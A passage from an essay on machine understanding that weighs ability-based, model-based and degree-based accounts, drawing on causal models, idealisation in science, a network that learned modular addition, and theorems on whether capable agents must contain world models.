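In model A the treatment does nothing. In model B it would have cured the patients in the last row, who did not take it. P(recovery | treated) is 1/2 in both models, but P(recovery | do(treat)) is 1/2 in model A and 3/4 in model B. Collecting more records of the same kind would never distinguish the two models, but a randomised trial would.

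Even a perfect trial leaves some questions open. In a third model, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated, and each kind makes up half of both the treated and untreated groups. The records look the same as before, and a trial would show a recovery rate of 1/2 with or without treatment, just as in model A. But if a patient took the treatment and did not recover, the probability that they would have recovered without it is 0 in model A and 1 in the third model. No experiment can directly settle which is correct, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

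An observed association can also be the opposite of the causal effect. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms those who lack it. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show. Of the patients who take it, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who do not. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it. A network trained on the hospital's records could forecast survival very well, but treating everyone because treated patients do better would cause more deaths than treating no one.

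Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, the facts at one level do not determine the facts at the next. Here "almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from observations if they add assumptions, for example about which variables influence which. The theorem is about what data determine, and it sets no limit on networks as such. A language model trained on reports of clinical trials has information about interventions, even though it never carried one out.

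### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward treats causal claims as claims about what would happen under interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) connects this view with Pearl's levels. By Woodward's test for understanding, someone who understands a thing can answer the question "What if things had been different?", and so can anticipate whether and how a change in one part would affect the others.

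Defenders of the model account say this test supports their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the philosopher Stephen Grimm's version, in which a person who understands a system has a map of what depends on what. The map is "mobile" because each item on it is a variable, and changing one variable's value changes the values that depend on it, whereas a sentence stating how things actually are has no variables to change.

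Philosophers who see understanding as an ability can use the test just as easily, since answering questions is something a system does. Henk de Regt's benchmark includes questions of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with philosophers who think understanding involves abilities, such as drawing new inferences. One example is a mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine. Alison Hills uses the term "cognitive control" for this kind of ability. On her account, a person may know that it is right to give to charity because the needy have a claim on us, but understanding also requires being able to reason with the connection between the two.

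The patient example shows how close the two camps are. A table could list, for each of the four kinds of patient, which treatment they took and what would happen with it and without it. This lookup table would contain the answer to every question about treatment and recovery at all three levels. It would also be a causal model, because a complete set of correct answers determines what depends on what. For a target this small, any system that fully passes Woodward's test has the information that the model account demands. Such a table is not feasible for large targets, and researchers now use mathematical proof to study whether a capable system must then contain a world model.

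The model account may still be too narrow about where that information has to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Greco separates what a person understands from the *vehicle* of understanding. A fuel gauge is a vehicle in this sense, because a driver uses it to form beliefs about the fuel and seldom thinks about the gauge itself. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, similarly holds that the primary objects of understanding are causal relationships in the world. Internal representations are the usual vehicle, but some philosophers suggest that a person could also learn how a device works by handling it, and form a mental map of it only afterwards. If so, the device itself temporarily fills the role that the model account assigns to an internal representation.

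### Whether the model must be true

Philosophers call understanding *factive* if it requires true or accurate representations. Jonathan Kvanvig, among others, thinks it does. One difficulty is that scientists rely on models they know to be false, such as frictionless planes. Chen and colleagues report that defenders of the factive view reply that a helpful idealisation does not owe its usefulness to its inaccurate part. Grimm (2006) agrees with the defenders in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* and cites Michael Strevens for a way to develop the reply.

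The falling-distance equation fits this reply well. It leaves out the air, which makes almost no difference to a stone dropped from a table. It correctly describes distance as growing with the square of time at a rate set by gravity, and a reader who takes the omission to mean that air hardly matters here also learns something true. The equation is no longer helpful for a skydiver, because air resistance becomes important.

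Kepler's vicarious hypothesis is a harder case. Its misplaced centre made its directions for Mars more accurate, so a false part of the model contributed to its success. A factivist can answer that the misplaced centre only helped Kepler predict, and that it gave nobody a better understanding of Mars. That answer is plausible, but it implies that we can't find the true part of a model by looking for the part that improves its predictions. Woodward's test is a better way to find it, because it includes questions about how far away Mars would be, or where it would appear from somewhere other than the Sun, and the model with the misplaced centre gives wrong answers to these.

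Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can reach understanding by luck. Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, which the reader's dyslexia happens to turn into truths. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard and others object that nobody can reach understanding by an accident like that. Trained networks fall somewhere between this reader and a careful scholar. Training keeps whatever reduces the network's error, so it is not blind luck, but what it keeps may be accurate or, like Kepler's centre, wrong but useful for prediction.

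### A law that nobody applies

Chen and colleagues raise the case of a pupil whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. This is a problem for the model account, because if the right representation were enough for understanding, the pupil would understand gravitation.

Yildirim and Paul's later definition adds a condition that answers the objection: an encoding that has no effect on behaviour is not a world model, however accurate it is. Chen and colleagues wonder whether this condition implicitly brings back the ability account. It does to some extent, but it requires only that the encoding affect behaviour, not that the behaviour succeed. A pupil who reasons with the law but then panics in the examination or makes an arithmetic mistake still meets the condition. On the model account, that pupil can therefore understand the law despite performing poorly. If the pupil keeps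 applying the law to the wrong quantities, the pupil's model probably represents what the law is about inaccurately.

The same worry arises whenever a probe finds something inside a network. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that networks of different designs can have similar patterns of activity even when they respond to different properties of their input. Yildirim and Paul cite an experiment on a small network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed appropriately.

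### Accurate in which respects?

No model matches its target in every respect. Craik wrote that any working model is "bound somewhere to break down", and his definition requires a match only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". This leaves open who chooses those aspects, and a lenient enough choice would make almost any successful system count as accurate.

Yildirim and Paul hold that how detailed an internal model needs to be depends on the task. A rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether a spilled liquid will run left or right, but tracing its exact path takes a finer one. They also describe work by Ho and colleagues, who propose that people plan a route through a maze using a simplified picture that includes only some of the walls, enough to keep the route short and reliable. Representing detail takes effort, so a sensible system includes only the detail that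 is worth that effort for its tasks.

This is a reasonable reply, but it makes accuracy relative to a set of questions. The vicarious hypothesis is accurate about the direction of Mars from the Sun and inaccurate about its distance, and there is no further fact about whether it is accurate overall. Defenders of the model account therefore have to name the relevant questions in advance, just as defenders of the ability account have to name the relevant abilities. Pearl's framework lets them do this exactly, by listing the variables and interventions that matter. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* takes this approach and states which family of interventions its comparisons allow.

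### A representation without a practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, objects on different grounds, arguing that an internal model, however rich and accurate, brings a system no closer to meaning. The argument draws on Wittgenstein's idea of language games, shared activities in which people use words and correct one another's use of them. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment. Others can ask for reasons, and the speaker has to answer for the claim if it turns out wrong. People can assess a language model's sentences in this way, but on Fenoglio's view the model takes on no commitments of its own.

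A world model does not change that, because it is "a representation without a practice". Making it more detailed only gives people a more elaborate object to interpret. Fenoglio considers a design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that discards detail irrelevant to its predictions. This looks like the selectiveness that Yildirim and Paul recommend, but the engineers set the objectives that determine what is relevant. The system cannot dispute those objectives in the way that members of a community can dispute what matters to them.

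One reply draws on other theories of meaning. Freire and colleagues mention *distributional semantics*, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, and *conceptual role semantics*, on which it depends on inferences such as the one from "dog" to "animal". A system could have meaning in either sense without belonging to a community, although Freire and colleagues doubt that the second theory fits how language models work. Another reply appeals to history, using an example from Chen and colleagues of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The label is connected with strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Fenoglio could accept this account and add that those people supplied all the meaning.

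Fenoglio's argument gives no reason to prefer the ability account, however. It applies to a system at any level of skill, and by design no behavioural test could count against it. Fenoglio also allows that richer representations may improve prediction and control. Fenoglio denies machines a standing among people who give and ask for reasons, but a system could lack that standing and still represent correctly how far away Mars is, why it seems to move backwards and what would happen if its orbit were different. Whether that counts as understanding Mars depends on whether understanding a planet requires being answerable for what one says about it. That requirement is surprising for a planet, but more plausible for a promise or a joke, because promises and jokes are part of what people do with one another.

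## The view that understanding comes in degrees and tolerates false models

The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P* of a gas to its volume *V* and its temperature *T* above absolute zero:

*PV* = *nRT*,

where *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant. Textbooks derive it by treating the molecules as points that take up no space and exert no forces on one another. No real gas is like that, yet someone who knows the law seems to understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Philosophers who take such cases at face value hold a *non-factive* account, on which understanding does not require every representation involved to be true.

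Understanding also seems to come in degrees. Chen and colleagues point out that if understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, people can do it better or worse. Combined with the idea that understanding tolerates false models, this gives a third answer to the question about machines, which is that a system can understand its target to some extent through a partly false model.

### What a false assumption contributes

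In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik separates a false assumption, such as that molecules are points, from the law that scientists derive with its help. The law has to be roughly true of the gases it explains, but the assumption need not be true of any gas. How much error the assumption introduces depends on the case. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 22.4 litres at 0 °C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.013 bar, while the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives 1.008. In a one-litre container the figures are 22.7 and 20.1 bar, a difference too large to ignore.

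Frictionless planes are similar. A block on a frictionless 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared, and a real block with a little friction might accelerate at 4.1. The first figure is wrong for every real ramp, but it isolates what gravity contributes at that angle, which is the same whatever the surface.

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists should leave out such details, because too much information hides the pattern. A complete record of every molecule in the can would contain the truth about its pressure, but nobody could tell from it that doubling the temperature doubles the pressure. Elgin adds in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand how fluids flow.

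Potochnik's best example comes from evolutionary biology. Game theorists explain cooperation by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Real inheritance doesn't work this way, but the assumption lets one model cover both bacteria and governments. Adding the genetics of one species would make the model more accurate for that species but useless for the other cases.

Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, describe the ideal gas law as arguably the front line of this debate, but both sides accept that idealisations help and both require some accuracy. They disagree about whether the false assumption is part of the understanding itself. On the factive view, it only helps people reach something true, for instance by marking which factors make no difference. Potochnik replies that a model of how strategies spread needs some assumption about inheritance,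 and that the false one is informative because it conveys that the real system of inheritance does not disturb the pattern.

A factivist can agree and point out that what the assumption conveys is true. For gases and ramps, the disagreement seems to be mostly about whether the false assumption itself counts as part of the understanding, or only the truth it conveys. Potochnik has a stronger argument from practice. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law even when they have more accurate equations, which is odd if more truth always means more understanding. Convenience might explain some of this practice, and Potochnik grants that a determined factivist could accommodate it.

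This view tolerates only some false assumptions. It excludes Kepler's misplaced centre for the orbit of Mars, for example, because the error simplified nothing and revealed no pattern. Elgin also requires that a person's whole network of commitments on a topic be grounded in fact and responsive to evidence, and that the person endorse it on reflection. It is doubtful that a trained network endorses anything, so Elgin's account may exclude the systems in question even though it allows false models.

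### Four conditions for a machine

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks less of the system. It understands a property of its target insofar as it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable *bridge principles* connect the terms of the model to the target.
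4. The system can use the model to derive, at least approximately, facts about the property.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so the model may simplify or distort. Freeborn trained a small network on a doughnut-shaped surface, giving it only numerical values at separate points in space. The surface it learned consists of flat pieces, so its shape is slightly wrong almost everywhere. But it has exactly one hole, like a doughnut, although the training data contained no explicit information about holes.

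Bridge principles fix what the input and output numbers stand for, such as seconds and metres. Freeborn requires them to be in place beforehand and to run automatically, so that nobody can reinterpret a bad answer to make it come out right. The fourth condition excludes cases in which only an outside researcher can extract the answer, so a successful probe alone does not meet it.

The conditions apply to each property separately, so a machine running Kepler's vicarious hypothesis could understand the direction of Mars quite well and its distance poorly.

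The phrase "insofar as" makes understanding a matter of degree in Freeborn's account. Freeborn illustrates this with the planets, where each step derives more from a deeper assumption. Tycho could estimate where Mars would be between two observations. Kepler derived its positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Gauss traced that weakening to a field that spreads evenly through space, so that at twice the distance it covers four times the area.

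### Counting bits

Freeborn makes "without memorising" more precise by borrowing a measure from information theory, the *minimum description length*. Let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits needed to list the data one by one. Let *L*(*H*) be the number needed to write down a hypothesis, and *L*(*D*|*H*) the number needed to correct the hypothesis so that it reproduces the data exactly. The hypothesis compresses the data if

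*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) < *L*(*D*).

Suppose someone measures how far an object falls at 1,000 known times, to the nearest tenth of a millimetre. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million values, enough for distances up to 105 metres, so the full list takes 20,000 bits. The formula *d* = 0.5*gt*² might take 200 bits to write down, including the value of *g*. If the measurements scatter within about 1.6 millimetres of the formula, the correction to each predicted distance is one of 32 possible values and takes five bits. The table below adds a third description, which joins 101 evenly spaced points with straight lines. These lines differ from the curve by up to 2.6 millimetres, so the corrections need six bits.

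| Description of the 1,000 distances | Bits for the description | Bits for the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every distance | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 100 straight pieces | 2,020 | 6,000 | 8,020 |
| Formula | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 |

The list saves no space, and the straight pieces save some, but less than the formula. With 10,000 measurements, the list would grow to 200,000 bits, while the formula would still take 200 bits plus its corrections. Like any description that has to grow with every new example, the list is a record of the examples.

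Freeborn holds that compression is necessary for understanding, because a system that achieves none has found no regularity to apply to the next case. But compression is not sufficient. If the experimenter happened to let heavier balls fall for longer, a rule that computed distance from weight would compress those records well but fail for a light ball dropped from a tower. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Freeborn therefore also requires the regularity to persist in other data from the same target, and the predictions to stay stable when an irrelevant feature changes. The degree of understanding depends on how compact the model is and the range of changes under which it still works.

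Even this does not account for causes. Models A and B in the earlier example of treatment and recovery fit the same records, so neither needs more corrections than the other. Freeborn acknowledges that causal understanding would need a stronger condition but does not develop one.

The measure is also hard to apply to a real network. The weights, written out in full, take up the same space whether they encode a rule or a list, so researchers have to estimate how much of that space the network effectively uses.

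### Adding on a circle

A network that learned a kind of arithmetic is the clearest test of these ideas, because researchers know both what it was supposed to learn and, unusually, the method it arrived at. In addition modulo 5, one adds as usual and keeps the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes work by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network on addition modulo 113. They showed it some of the 12,769 possible sums but never gave it a rule.

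The network soon answered every training sum correctly but nearly every other sum wrongly, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to almost 100 percent. The researchers had added *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and the jump did not happen without it.

Inside, they found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. With five numbers, each step is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Then

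216° + 288° = 504°,

which is one full turn of 360° and another 144°, the position of 2. The circle takes care of the remainder, so the network never has to divide.

The network holds each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

For 216° and 288° this gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, which is the cosine of 144°. A matching rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. Here the answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.309, and the others get −0.809.

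With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using about five circles at once, with steps of different sizes. On a second circle with steps twenty times as large, for example, the neighbour scores only 0.44. A number 17 steps away scores 0.998 on that circle, because the larger steps bring it almost back to the same place, but it scores 0.59 on the first circle, and only the right answer scores 1 on both.

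By disabling the parts that do this, and separately disabling everything else, the researchers could follow how the circle method formed during training while the memorised answers still dominated. Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network and examined its scores for all 12,769 sums. The scores were concentrated in a few wave patterns, as expected if they depend only on the total. A memorised list should need a broad mixture of patterns.

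Beckmann and Queloz think an exact method in such unfamiliar terms meets the factive requirement, because the trigonometric rules it relies on are true. But true rules are not enough to show that the method represents its target accurately. Ptolemy's geometry was also valid, yet his model wrongly had Mars travelling on an epicycle.

A better reason is that the numbers modulo 113 form a loop. Adding 1 moves one place along, and 113 such steps lead back to the start. Turns through multiples of 1/113 of a circle combine in the same way, so every sum has its own matching combination of turns. The observed directions of Mars left its distance undetermined, but addition modulo 113 has no further facts behind its results that the circle could misdescribe. The circle is therefore an accurate representation, and the long division taught at school is no more accurate. This covers only one operation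 with one modulus, and Freeborn sees no sign in it of a general grasp of arithmetic.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that neural networks often acquire real understanding but usually fall short of a scientific ideal. A model that met this ideal would use explicit terms, derive what it explains from something more basic, and cover many cases with few principles.

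A network's understanding is *misaligned* when its internal quantities do not match the natural variables of the target. Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho's observations of Mars. One learned curves for the planet's longitude and latitude over time. It reproduced the backward loops but contained nothing corresponding to an orbit. The other had to describe the motion using the dimensions and timing of an ellipse. It arrived at an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of about 0.093 and 687. It did better largely because Freeborn had built in Kepler's insight that the orbit is an ellipse.

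Freeborn sometimes describes misaligned terms as ones that are hard for people to read, but a term can be hard to read without being misaligned. The circles in the arithmetic network fit their target perfectly, yet it took researchers considerable work to find them.

*Non-reductive* understanding does not derive the behaviour from anything more basic. The straight pieces in the table of falling distances are non-reductive because they follow the curve without a law that would produce it. They are also *weakly unifying*, meaning that evidence for one part lends little support to the others. The accuracy of the piece covering one to two seconds is no reason to trust the piece covering three to four, whereas the formula's accuracy at two seconds is some reason to trust it at four.

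Networks end up with patchworks because they are flexible enough to fit data in pieces, and because training, which works by small improvements, tends to find rules that work locally before it finds a general one. Once the error is low, little pushes the network to reorganise. In the arithmetic network, weight decay provided that push, and there was a simple rule to find.

This plausibly explains a tendency, but Freeborn's own experiments do little to show how common it is, since all of them produced at least some of the structure Freeborn was looking for. The case for "usually" depends on other people's studies. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that traced how the language model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the total at roughly 92, and others computed that it ends in 95 and in 5. Together they produced the right answer, though no single part carried out the whole addition.

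Human understanding can be fractured too. A physicist catching a ball does not solve Newton's equations, and would probably miss the ball on the Moon. Freeborn still counts this as understanding, so fracture is a reason to call a machine's understanding partial rather than fake.

### Kinds as well as degrees

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding in language models into three kinds. *Conceptual* understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. For example, a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified this pattern, the model described itself as the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts and can track changes. *Principled* understanding replaces many separate facts with a procedure that generates them, as in the arithmetic network.

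Beckmann and Queloz agree with Freeborn about the patchwork, which they call a "motley mix": cruder mechanisms run alongside better ones and sometimes override them. Researchers found one mechanism that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd. Another team removed weights that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived, which suggests that the two depend on partly separate mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a right answer is not enough to tell which mechanism produced it, and so deserves less trust than the same answer from a person who prefers simple, general explanations. This comparison may be too generous to people, who also reject valid arguments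 because they dislike the premises.

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish *crystallised* understanding, which training has fixed, from *fluid* understanding, the ability to work out a new principle on the spot. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, extends this distinction by imagining two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give the same answer to every question about the map, including new questions about routes, so no test on that map can tell them apart. But when both receive reports on a new set of passages between the places, covering all fifteen possible connections, one system draws a new map and the other keeps the old one.

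Wu separates other abilities in the same way. A system may be able to apply a new rule when someone states it but unable to find that rule from examples. It may be able to learn from well-chosen examples but unable to choose them, and it may not retain what it learns. Wu insists that these abilities do not form a single scale, since a simple learner may be able to make maps that an expert map user cannot.

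The circle method justifies crediting the trained network with the ability to do sums it has never seen, but not with the ability to identify a different operation from a few examples. The training process did discover a method, but that process is distinct from the network it produced. Wu similarly credits success at puzzles with hidden rules to the whole system that solved them, including any program around the language model that generated and checked candidate rules.

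Wu's argument is about what we can conclude from the evidence, and it leaves open what real systems can do. But it makes degrees of understanding harder to compare. If one system can be better than another at using a model but worse at acquiring one, "more understanding" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which ability is meant. Freeborn's two measures raise the same problem, since one model may be more compact and another may still work after more changes.

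### If everything understands a little

A sceptic may object that treating understanding as a matter of degree avoids the question of whether a system understands. Kelvin's tide predictor seems to meet all four of Freeborn's conditions. It contains a compact model of the tide at one port, it tracks the height of the water without storing past heights, its dials connect it to the target, and turning the handle derives the prediction. If a set of pulleys understands the tides to some degree, then it means very little to say that a language model understands English.

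Freeborn can accept the example. The account is deliberately thin, and the predictor's understanding is slight because it covers one property at one port and survives few changes there. A scale with a low threshold can still be used to distinguish between systems, just as a thermometer is useful even though everything has some temperature. The arithmetic network answered its training sums perfectly before and after its sudden improvement, so a yes-or-no verdict based on those sums would have missed the change, but Freeborn's measures detect it. Like Beckmann and Queloz, Freeborn would rather ask what a system understands, how far and under which conditions, than settle whether machines understand at all.

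That is a good reply for research, but it is less help to a hospital deciding whether to rely on a network. The hospital needs a threshold, which has to come from the harm mistakes would cause, not from the scale of understanding.

Saying that understanding comes in degrees also does not settle the older disagreement between the ability account and the model account, because they still disagree about what to measure. Block's complete table of conversations would rank near the top on a scale of ability, but it would score zero on Freeborn's scale because it compresses nothing.

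## Does successful prediction require a model of the world?

If a system had to model a target to predict it well, the same systems would count as understanding on both the ability account and the model account. Researchers have proved several theorems that roughly establish such a requirement, but only for systems that succeed at a wide range of tasks.

### A walker on a line

Five positions lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. A walker starts at position 3 and at each step moves left, stays or moves right, but may not step off either end. A system receives the list of moves so far and must output which moves are legal next.

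For this task the system needs only three classes of position. At position 1 the walker can stay or go right, and at position 5 it can stay or go left. At positions 2, 3 and 4 every move is legal, so a system that treats those three alike will never give a wrong answer.

Now suppose that the system must also say whether any longer series of moves is legal. Series of one or two moves are enough to tell all five positions apart:

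| Position | left | right | left, left | right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 2 | legal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 3 | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| 4 | legal | legal | legal | illegal |
| 5 | legal | illegal | legal | illegal |

Suppose a perfect predictor were in the same internal state after two lists of moves, one ending at position 2 and the other at position 3. Its answer depends only on its state and the question, so it would give the same answer about "left, left" both times, and one of those answers would be wrong. No two rows of the table are alike, so the same argument applies to any pair of positions, and the predictor needs at least five states. Five are enough because two lists that end at the same position allow exactly the same continuations, so the predictor doesn't need to store how the walker got there.

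The easier task, predicting the next legal move, needs only three classes if the system can reread the whole list before each answer. A system that carries forward only its current state needs five, because a step left from "somewhere in the middle" may or may not lead to the end. Its states must also follow one another as the positions do, so a move to the right leads from a state for 2 to a state for 3. Yildirim and Paul require a world model to preserve structure in this way.

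In general, two histories belong in the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything the system might later observe, whatever actions follow. A perfect predictor has to distinguish between these classes, but not between histories within a class. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the condition "whatever actions follow" matters. In its example, one action resets a hidden bit by a fair coin toss, another holds it fixed, and both give a noisy reading of it. If readings are right four times in five, each one multiplies or divides the odds on the bit's value by four. A long run of holds can produce odds of 4 to 1, 16 to 1, 64 to 1 and so on without limit, and a perfect predictor needs a separate state for each.

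But a controller that holds at most twice before resetting gets no more than three readings of any one bit, so only seven different odds can arise. A system could predict all of this controller's observations with a small model that contains nothing about a tenth hold.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

An older result, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), seems to imply that anything that controls its surroundings well must model them. In their set-up, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. Regulation is best when the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, is as low as possible.

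Suppose a heating and cooling unit responds to the weather. If it heats a room on some cold days but not others, the room's temperature varies. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome would reduce the entropy of the outcomes, so an optimal unit never lets the same weather lead to different outcomes. Where several responses have the same outcome, the simplest optimal unit always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the weather, which is all that "model" means in Conant and Ashby's theorem. They acknowledged that other optimal regulators may not be models, and called those unnecessarily complex.

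The usual reading of the good regulator theorem, that every good regulator contains a model, claims much more than the theorem proves. In a room so well insulated that its temperature never changes, the simplest optimal unit does nothing. Doing nothing whatever the weather is still a function of the weather, so under the theorem a switched-off unit would count as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection about regulators that always do the same thing. John Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so it has nothing to work out. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The strong reading persists even in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which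 denies that the theorem has any bearing on machine consciousness but grants "entirely" that regulation needs internal models.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. Here, a system is a good regulator if, from a suitable start, it keeps conditions within set limits indefinitely. The paper shows that an observer can always match each of the system's internal states to a set of possible states of its surroundings, and treat that set as the system's "beliefs", so that the beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings come in.

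The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The beliefs are an interpretation the observer chooses, so the theorem does not support an account of models that requires representations inside the system.

### Coping with changed conditions

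A doorstop does one job in one set of conditions. More recent theorems are about *agents*, systems that choose actions to pursue a goal, and apply only to agents that succeed in many situations.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the conditions it depends on. This excludes decisions like a move in chess. They assume that the best decision depends on those conditions, and that the agent still decides well after interventions on the variables involved, including interventions that happen only with some probability.

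The agent's decisions then reveal what causes what. Suppose an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella, has no forecast, and scores a point if it takes one on a wet day or leaves it on a dry day. It should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one half. Rain normally falls on 30 percent of days. Now tell the agent that with probability *q* someone will make it rain, and that otherwise the weather will take its usual course. The chance of rain becomes

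*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*),

which reaches one half at *q* = 2/7. Anyone who sees a perfect agent change its mind at 2/7 can work backwards to the 30 percent.

To find the causes of rain, one repeats this while setting other variables to chosen values. Pushing a barometer's needle to "low" leaves the agent's switching point at 2/7, because the needle does not affect the weather. Lowering the air pressure itself might raise the chance of rain to 40 percent, and the agent would then switch at *q* = 1/6.

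Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, optimal decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for approximately optimal decisions.

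Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. An agent that responds correctly to every intervention has, in effect, the answers to Pearl's second level of questions, and a complete set of those answers is a causal model. The theorem adds that simple choices, such as whether to take an umbrella, contain enough information to reconstruct the model.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues instead vary the goals and keep the environment fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the current state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. They assume that, for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They also assume that the agent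 does not choose at random, but they assume nothing about how it was built or trained.

Their method recovers the transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the walker's moves sometimes fail, and "right" works from position 3 with probability 0.7. The agent must attempt this move ten times, returning to position 3 each time, and succeed either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first action must show which alternative it is pursuing.

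With *r* = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65 percent, so a perfect agent pursues "more than". With *r* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so it switches to "at most". An observer who sees the switch can conclude that the probability of success lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer goals narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete table of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

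If *P* is a true probability, the error in its estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For *P* = 0.7 and an agent that achieves 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.07 with goals of 101 steps and 0.007 with goals of 10,001 steps. With the longer goals, the error is at most about 0.02 even for an agent that achieves only 10 percent of the best possible rate.

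Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless. But the average error still shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the formula predicts.

The formula gives no limit on the error when *n* = 1, and a second theorem shows that no other method would do better. An agent that considers only its next step can choose perfectly without knowing the probabilities. For example, "right" is the best move for getting from position 3 to position 4 in one step, whether it works 99 percent of the time or 1 percent. Richens and colleagues present their main theorem as an answer to Brooks, but the lowest layer of Brooks's robot, which only steered away from nearby obstacles, seems to be exempt from it.

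An agent with a single long-term goal also reveals little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) quantifies how much someone who knew nothing about an environment would learn from an optimal policy for one goal. For a wide class of goals, the answer in bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With five states and three actions, that is about 7.9 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 60 independent probabilities.

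### What near-perfect success leaves open

Suppose the system that treats positions 2, 3 and 4 alike answers for all three as if the walker were at 3. With nine possible series of two moves from each of five positions, there are 45 questions. The system gets only two wrong, "left, left" from position 2 and "right, right" from position 4, so it scores over 95 percent without distinguishing between the middle positions.

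Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculates this kind of slack for an agent that bets on one of two outcomes. Let *m* be the amount by which the likelier outcome's probability exceeds one half, and let *w* be the probability that the agent bets on the other one. The fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses is

*w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

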